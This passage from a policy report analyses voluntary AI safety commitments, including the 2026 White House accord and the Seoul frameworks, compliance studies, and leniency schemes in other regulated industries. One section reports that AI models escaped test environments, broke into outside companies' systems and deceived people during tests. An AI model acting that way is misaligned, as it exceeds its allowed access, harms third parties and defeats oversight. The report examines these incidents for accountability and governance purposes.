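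The White House offered no leniency in the text of the commitments. It called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said it would pursue both executive action and bipartisan legislation. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress had still not passed a law on the same issues by December 2026. Companies therefore faced no new federal law, as they might have under a bargain, although the Biden administration had wanted binding rules.

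The July commitments on testing covered only models beyond the industry frontier, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release its best model yet without having to red-team it. A later version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, closed that gap by comparing each new model with the same company's most advanced one. It still excluded any new model weaker than the company's best, even if that model was dangerous in some particular way.

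Neither version ties release decisions to bad test results. Ee and O'Brien point out that the July text does not require companies to show senior staff the results before they approve a model, or to let outside experts test the version the public will use. A company could find a serious danger, report it publicly and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

The government can still enforce such promises through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The commission has previously treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as deception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). It could easily prove that a company had not issued a report on a new model, but would find it hard to show that the company had failed to "prioritize"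 research on bias.

### Government access before release

The Trump administration first sought early access to models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

Trump extended the idea to other developers in an executive order on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary framework for frontier models, alongside measures on cybersecurity and cybercrime (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The framework asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) presents the order as a sharp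 change for a president who had mostly left AI companies alone.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that officials feared criminals or foreign governments could use models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to attack critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order set the access period at 90 days. The administration cut it to 30 and changed little else of substance before Trump signed. If officials shortened the period to persuade companies to take part, the cut was a concession and the clearest sign of bargaining in any of the federal pledges. They may instead have decided that 90 days was too long to hold up American products.

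The order does not let the government approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). If government testers found on day 20 that a model could break into power station control systems, they could warn the developer and start fixing the power stations, but the developer could still release the model on day 30. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told CGTN (2026) that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power to block systems posing an unacceptable risk to national security.

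The administration finalized the testing framework in August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had gone to the White House to review a draft. Only companies that might take part would learn the details, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) also found no plan to publish it. Some smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

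There is a good reason to keep some of the framework secret, because a list of the cyberattacks that the government tests for could help an attacker choose a target. But the government could publish the general terms without that risk, such as which models qualify, how long the tests last and what a company should do if its model fails. Without those terms, outsiders cannot check whether a participant has kept its promise or what it received in return. Secrecy also makes Section 5 hard to use, because it is difficult to deceive the public about a promise it has never seen.

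### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order that Trump signed the same day, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The signatories were chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories.

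The companies signed the pledge after several of their models broke into outside systems during tests. They agreed to "four layers of controls and audits", which The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and which results are too dangerous |
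| Internal team | To have staff ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems | How many people to assign, and whether they can delay a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent organisation assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Whom to hire, what to show them and what to publish |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from the staff and auditors and ensure that the company fixes any problems | What counts as fixed |

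The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company defines what is intended, which favours modest promises, as with the Illinois audit. The reports go to the company's directors, whereas signatories of the EU code must send an unredacted safety framework to the AI Office. A board committee can still be useful, because directors who have received a written warning will find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing.

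The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, but committed to them whether or not a law required it, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). In this respect the accord is firmer than the 2023 commitments, which were due to end once a law replaced them. However, the companies contemplated a law that would codify the same four layers and did not endorse a stricter one.

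Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a broken promise as deception, which would be easy to prove if a company never hired an auditor but much harder if the dispute were over whether its controls were "robust".

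Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, told reporters that the agreement was only "a start", Basu reports.

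Amodei and Sacks could both cite the accord's text for support, because it mentions future law but doesn't commit anyone to seek it. Amodei's remark shows that a company can sign without agreeing to oppose legislation. If the White House wanted the accord to quiet demands for regulation, it did not succeed with Anthropic.

### Deadlines for auditors and boards

The accord gave no dates for its four layers. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

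Members of this task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines and names SpaceX instead of xAI; Musk runs both.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Assign some of its own staff to monitor safety, appoint an outside auditor, and announce when and how it will introduce technical safety controls |
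| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent directors review its compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. In January, reporters can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that has none will have missed a deadline. The board review is a weaker commitment because the White House says only that the companies "will aim to" hold it, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

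The deadlines require a company to have an auditor in place a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Stan notes that the audit has no completion deadline, so directors could meet at the end of January before the auditor has produced any findings. A company could meet all five commitments without any outsider having judged its models or controls.

The standards are also undefined. Each company sets its own minimum, and the published commitments do not specify who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, how independent the auditor must be, or whether anyone outside the company will read the results. They also set no consequence for missing a deadline. The task force could fill some of these gaps at later meetings. If it reviewed the audits and publicly named companies that fell behind, the accord would have some of the supervision that the September text lacked.

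### The bill that failed on the day of the signing

Earlier on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. A single objection defeats such a request, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

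The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

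Trump's voluntary scheme lets a developer offer 30 days of access or none. Warner's bill would have required 45 days and given the board standards to enforce if the tests went badly. The bill also addressed incidents like those that preceded the accord. The accord's signatories promise to fix such problems themselves, but none of its four layers requires them to report these problems to the government.

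Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies about to hold record initial public offerings would restrain themselves if doing so lowered their share price. Cruz replied that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. He was still working on his own bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

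The failed request is weak evidence about how much support the bill had, because one objection can block a bill this way even if the other 99 senators favour it. Warner could have expected an objection and may have asked mainly to put Republicans on record. The accord doesn't explain Cruz's objection very well either, because the White House released its text later that day and his stated reasons would have applied without the accord.

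### Whether the companies received anything in return

The accord traded regulatory forbearance for commitments only if the government might otherwise have regulated. Two weeks before the signing, Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives were by then calling for regulation themselves, but neither the president nor Congress was rushing to provide it.

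Congress posed a more serious threat, at least briefly. On 10 September the bill from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar seemed close to being introduced. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were also pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

That momentum faded before the accord was signed. By 16 September, the window for passing a law before the November elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Around the same time, the Senate blocked an "AI Emergency Button Act" that Republican John Kennedy had tried to advance by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Hours before the signing, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had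 stalled. Cruz said they did not yet have bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Given this sequence, the accord probably did not stop a law in September. Senators' disputes over how far the bill should go were already public on 11 September and are enough to explain the delay, though senators may also have slowed down because they knew a White House meeting was coming.

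The best evidence that the pledge mattered comes from House Speaker Mike Johnson. After the White House lunch, he committed to no legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its internal controls and layers of review. His response fits the blocker hypothesis, in which a pledge displaces a law by giving politicians who do not want to act something else to offer the public. But Johnson leads the president's party in the House, and without the accord he might have given another reason for waiting.

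Some of the president's fellow Republicans saw the pledge as preparation for rules rather than a substitute for legislation. Senator Thom Tillis called the meeting a way of "getting the process started" and suggested that self-imposed standards could lead to some form of certification. Hawley called for mandatory testing before release on the same day.

In the running example from the economic models described earlier, a company would accept an effort of up to 4.7 if signing such a pledge lowered the chance of a law from 0.3 to 0.1, which might describe the next few years. If the chance of a law before the election was only 0.05, and signing lowered it to 0.04, the company would accept an effort of only about 1. The accord's flexible wording fits the smaller figure better, since a company that already had internal safety staff and outside evaluators could comply with little extra effort.

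The companies do not seem to have thought the accord removed the longer-term threat of legislation. Three days after the signing, industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). Warner had promised to keep pushing his bill, and Schatz wanted the Senate to take up AI in the session after the election. A voluntary pledge may be more useful against that later threat, because companies can point to auditors and board committees as proof that a law is unnecessary. They could also use these to argue for a law that only copies the accord.

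Companies had other reasons to sign. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. At the event, Trump also repeated his support for building data centres quickly. This was not a new concession, but good relations with the president are valuable to companies that need power and land. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025, so for OpenAI at least, those relations predate the accord.

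Legislators' behaviour in 2027 should provide better evidence of the accord's effect on legislation than anything available so far. If senators cite the accord as a reason to drop their earlier support for mandatory testing, it will have lowered the chance of a law. If a bill instead adopts the four layers and adds a government inspector, public reports and penalties, the accord will have given the bill's drafters a starting point. Continued deadlock over state preemption would be weak evidence either way, since that dispute began well before anyone signed.

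## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

The accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026, so nobody can yet judge whether its signatories will keep their promises. But AI companies have made similar promises since 2023, and several groups have tried to measure how many the companies kept.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed measurement, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration. Seven companies made the original commitments, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

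The research team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. The promise on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed, by 31 December 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

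The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of three points. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right because eleven zeros and a top score of two points limit the average to 20.8%.

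These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, would score zero on that commitment. Nondisclosure is a less convincing explanation for the second-lowest result, an average of 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Companies that offer rewards for such reports have good reason to advertise them, so the eight companies that scored zero probably offered none.

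Companies can also score highly while doing little to keep a promise. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many earned those points because they made no models that generate either. All 16 received a point for joining a forum for sharing information, since each belonged to the same government consortium. But only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let federal testers examine their models. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it, so Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

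The study also has no measurement from before the pledge. The automated part of its search covered actions from the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing. The original seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. If so, much of the difference comes from which companies signed first and would have existed without any pledge.

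### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each framework to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how the company would stay below them. Each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds.

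The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise by the deadline of 10 February 2025, according to a press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025). Meta and xAI had published frameworks around that time, so the complaint against them was at least partly about what the frameworks contained.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has since tracked who published what. Its lists from December 2025, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, give the following count for the original 16:

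- Ten had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.
- Two had published something else. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- Four had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

Four more companies joined after the summit. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not.

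The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework as of June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has also signed the EU code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework privately, but that would not fulfil a promise to publish one.

METR also compared the contents of the twelve published frameworks. All of them described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates, but other elements were less common.

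| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

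Six companies had every element: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the Seoul text requires thresholds and conditions for halting both development and release, only these six of the original 16 had published what they promised. If conditions for halting a release are enough, Amazon and xAI had too.

METR recorded whether each framework addressed each subject, so its comparison cannot show whether companies follow their frameworks. Some gaps exist because a company had a different purpose in mind for its framework. Cohere's deals mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, while the Seoul text called for a focus on severe risks. Companies also revise their frameworks often, which makes compliance harder to judge. Anthropic issued three new versions of its policy between February and April 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

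Compliance with the Seoul promise is easier to judge than compliance with the 2023 commitments because the Seoul signatories agreed to publish a specific document, a safety framework, by February 2025. A signatory that had not published one by then had broken its promise, whatever it was doing privately.

### Reports on particular models

Companies have also been late with safety reports on major models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, until April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

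Not all of these cases are clearly broken promises. Google and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 to report on significant new models, but the text set no deadline and covered only models beyond the existing frontier. Google's report was late for people already using the model, but the delay did not clearly violate the commitment, and GPT-4.1 probably fell outside it. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, and the Seoul text contains only a general promise to report capabilities and limitations. A delay as long as xAI's would breach the EU code's deadlines.

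In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's own framework, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework calls for special protections against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research if the model poses a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In OpenAI's view, the model needed the extra protections only if it could also work autonomously for long periods.

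OpenAI's reading may be correct, but a company that both writes and interprets a promise can settle any ambiguity in its own favour. OpenAI gave its interpretation in the report it published with the model. The Midas Project could allege a violation of law only because California's SB 53 had begun the month before to require large developers to follow their frameworks.

There is also evidence that OpenAI kept one of its promises. Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company has no plans to release it. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security. The framework called for this step, but the voluntary promise may not have been the main reason for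 it, because SB 53 was already in force and one of OpenAI's tests had gone badly wrong a few weeks earlier.

### Independent grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes grades for leading developers about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used public material and the companies' survey answers. Each expert gave letter grades and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the overall grades alongside each company's record on the Seoul promise.

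| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Seoul promise to publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Published |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Published |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Published |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Signed but did not publish |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Did not sign |
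| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Published |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Signed but did not publish |

The experts used their own idea of good practice to grade companies, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke a promise. DeepSeek, for example, received a failing grade although it never made the Seoul promise. The panel included founders of advocacy groups, and readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The small gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may mean nothing, but the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too large to dismiss.

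The grades show that a published framework can be worth little. xAI has one but scored below Z.ai, which has none, and Alibaba Cloud, which never promised one. METR had reported that xAI's framework included conditions for halting a release, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Signing the EU code is not closely related to a company's grade either. Mistral signed all three chapters and came last, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. But the institute collected its evidence before the AI Office could enforce the Act, and could not see what signatories had sent the Office privately. The next editions will be a better test of whether signatories improve once the Office can enforce the Act.

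### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had gained access to outside systems during security tests. These incidents are the most serious test so far of the companies' voluntary commitments.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models came to light because Hugging Face noticed it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming a developer, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

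The news led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the earliest dated from April and that neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside contractor that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

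Meta disclosed a similar case days later. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, names the Israeli company Irregular as the tester involved with all three developers. Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models were separate from the Hugging Face attack. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found further incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found that models had deceived real people during its tests.

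The full number of security incidents is unknown. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. Many may turn out to be minor. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The companies were keeping one of their promises when these incidents happened. In 2023 they had agreed to test their models for dangerous cyber capabilities and to involve outside experts. None of the eight commitments required them to make sure the tests did no harm. The promise to secure model weights is about theft, and nobody stole any weights in these incidents. The Seoul commitments come closer to requiring this, because the companies agreed to manage risks "when developing and deploying" their models, but that wording is too general to settle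 whether a particular test environment was good enough.

For Anthropic and Meta, the incidents mostly suggest that the promise was too weak. A contractor's mistake does not prove that a developer broke its commitment, although the developer remains responsible for choosing and supervising its contractors. Anthropic's failure to notice the first break-in for about three months is harder to excuse. The September 2026 accord has since added a promise that models will not hack or access systems in unintended ways, which suggests that the earlier texts did not cover this behavior.

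The case that OpenAI broke a promise is stronger. Its framework requires "appropriate security controls" during the development of any model that reaches its "High" level. OpenAI had already placed the older GPT-5.3-Codex at that level for cybersecurity, so the more capable models in the July test had probably reached it too. The models escaped, and OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. OpenAI could argue that its controls were "appropriate", but that would be hard to defend because they failed for days without anyone noticing.

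California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public by claiming to test its models under constant oversight. If a court agrees, this will be a clear case of a developer breaking its word. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNBC it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major lab had experienced. The state is suing under its general law against unfair business practices and public nuisance law, and seeks $2,500 per violation along with other remedies.

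Companies disclosed more than the law required. A California emergency-services official told a state hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

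OpenAI's admission is only modest evidence of good faith, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was likely to keep looking for the attacker. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence because the companies its models had broken into did not know about the break-ins. But Anthropic started looking only after a rival's failure had become public.

### What the record implies for a leniency scheme

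Nearly all of these promises earned the companies no legal benefit, and breaking them carried no specific penalty. In the leniency model described earlier, a company that loses nothing by breaking its promises would keep only those that suit it anyway. The record fits this prediction fairly well. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but only two had tested for every risk on the list.

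The study's 53% average, however, comes from a period when companies had some reason to fear a law. Its evidence ends in December 2024, while the Biden administration, which wanted binding rules, was still in office. Companies could do worse at keeping promises made under a weaker threat. Their conduct since January 2026 is also a poor guide to how well they keep purely voluntary promises, because SB 53 now gives large developers' frameworks legal force.

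A scheme that withdraws leniency after a breach should improve on this record most readily where a promise is easy to keep and check. Publishing a framework is far less of a burden than delaying a model, and an authority can see at once whether a company has done it. Mistral could be a useful test, though outsiders will learn the result only if Mistral or the AI Office discloses it. If the company has given the Office a framework, having never published one for Seoul, the EU's combination of law and easier compliance has achieved something that a voluntary promise alone did not.

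Rewards would do less about breaches that the company itself has not noticed. Anthropic had the records of its tests and still took about three months to find the first break-in. A regulator with less access would probably take longer, and in the model, a low chance of detection sharply reduces what a company will spend on keeping its commitments. The threat of losing leniency could also discourage a company from searching 141,000 old test runs for its own mistakes. An authority could reduce that problem by treating mistakes more leniently when the company reports them than when outsiders discover them.

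Leniency would also be wasted on companies that sign and then do little. In the White House study, the companies that signed in September 2023 could show evidence, on average, for less than half of what they had promised. If the government had treated them more leniently when they signed, it would have rewarded promises it could not confirm they had kept. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, showing what they have done and, ideally, what they would not have done without the commitment. A government could wait for that report before granting any leniency.

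## Lighter inspection for volunteers in workplaces, pollution control, aviation and nuclear power

AI companies have received little in return for their promises, so evidence about lighter inspection must come from industries where regulators have offered it for decades. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects some volunteers' workplaces less often. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered volunteers fewer inspections and smaller fines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spares people punishment when they report their own mistakes. Nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

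| Scheme | Entry test | Benefit | Check | How the benefit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, since 1982 | A working safety system, a low injury rate and no recent wilful violations | No routine inspections | Yearly reports by the site; an OSHA visit every three to five years for the best sites | OSHA asks the site to withdraw or expels it |
| EPA's audit policy, since 1995 | Finding, reporting and correcting a violation | A smaller fine | EPA review of each disclosure | No relief for repeat violations or serious harm |
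| EPA's Performance Track, 2000–2009 | An environmental management system, a clean legal record, improvement goals and contact with the local community | Low priority for routine inspections; less paperwork | Yearly reports by the facility; EPA visits to a minority | Removal, or failure to renew after three years |
| Aviation incident reporting, since 1976 | Prompt report of an unintentional mistake | No fine or licence suspension | Review by NASA staff or a joint committee | No protection for crimes or deliberate violations |
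| INPO, since 1979 | Operating a nuclear plant | Cheaper insurance; the regulator relies on INPO to accredit training | Inspection by peers about every two years | Suspension of membership |

### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

To be exempt from routine OSHA inspections, a workplace must have run a safety management system for at least a year and have an injury rate below an average for its industry. Three to five OSHA staff then spend about four days checking injury records, interviewing workers and walking through the site. The best sites join the Star programme, which has no time limit. OSHA still inspects members after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. These entry requirements are much stricter than those of the EU code, which a developer can join by signing.

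OSHA was less strict with sites once they had joined, according to *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. The programme's files did not record how OSHA's regional offices had responded, so the auditors asked staff. Five sites had withdrawn, OSHA had put five on conditional status for a year, and three cases were still open. The other 17 had stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of those 17 had three separate deaths. Another had ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious, and kept its Star status.

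The 32 deaths do not prove that member sites were dangerous. Membership grew from roughly 520,000 workers to 885,000 over the period, so the death rate was about one a year per 100,000 workers, compared with about four nationally. But few member sites were in farming, fishing and other especially deadly industries, so the comparison makes the programme look better than it should.

Injury rates are a better test, because OSHA required members to keep them low. In 2007, 12% of sites had at least one three-year average rate above their industry's. One Star site had also exceeded its industry's rate in each of the previous four years. These figures may be too favourable. Where GAO could compare the rates sites reported with those OSHA's reviewers found on visits, the two differed at 35% of sites. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7 injuries per 100 workers. Some employees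 said managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries.

OSHA also had a reason to keep weak members. Its national office set each region targets for recruiting new sites, and membership grew from 1,039 to 2,174 in five years. Several regional administrators said they would struggle to expand further with the staff they had. In August 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009) ordered OSHA's offices to change how they ran the programme in response to the audit.

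### Smaller fines for companies that report themselves

The EPA's audit policy rewards a company for reporting a particular violation. An environmental fine usually has two parts, one that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law and one that punishes the company. The EPA waives the punitive part if the company found the violation through systematic checks, reported it within 21 days and corrected it, usually within 60. If the company found the violation some other way but met the other conditions, the EPA waives three-quarters of the punitive part.

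Suppose a company saved $40,000 by breaking the law and would normally face a further $100,000 as punishment. It pays $40,000 if its own audit found the violation and $65,000 if it found the violation by chance. Either way it gives up the money it saved, so it cannot profit by committing the violation and confessing later.

More than 90% of the violations companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 were minor failures in reporting and record keeping. Disclosure still seems to have helped regulators identify companies that were policing themselves. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators moved enforcement resources away from companies that disclosed violations, and that these companies then improved their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version of the paper (Toffel and Short, 2008) found fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals after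 disclosure, but the evidence was strong only for sites with clean records.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when facilities keep a promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

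These findings raise a problem for a scheme that rewards companies with lighter inspection, because close inspection seems to be part of why they keep their promises. A regulator could reduce the problem by relaxing inspections only after a company has built up a good record and still inspecting a few members at random.

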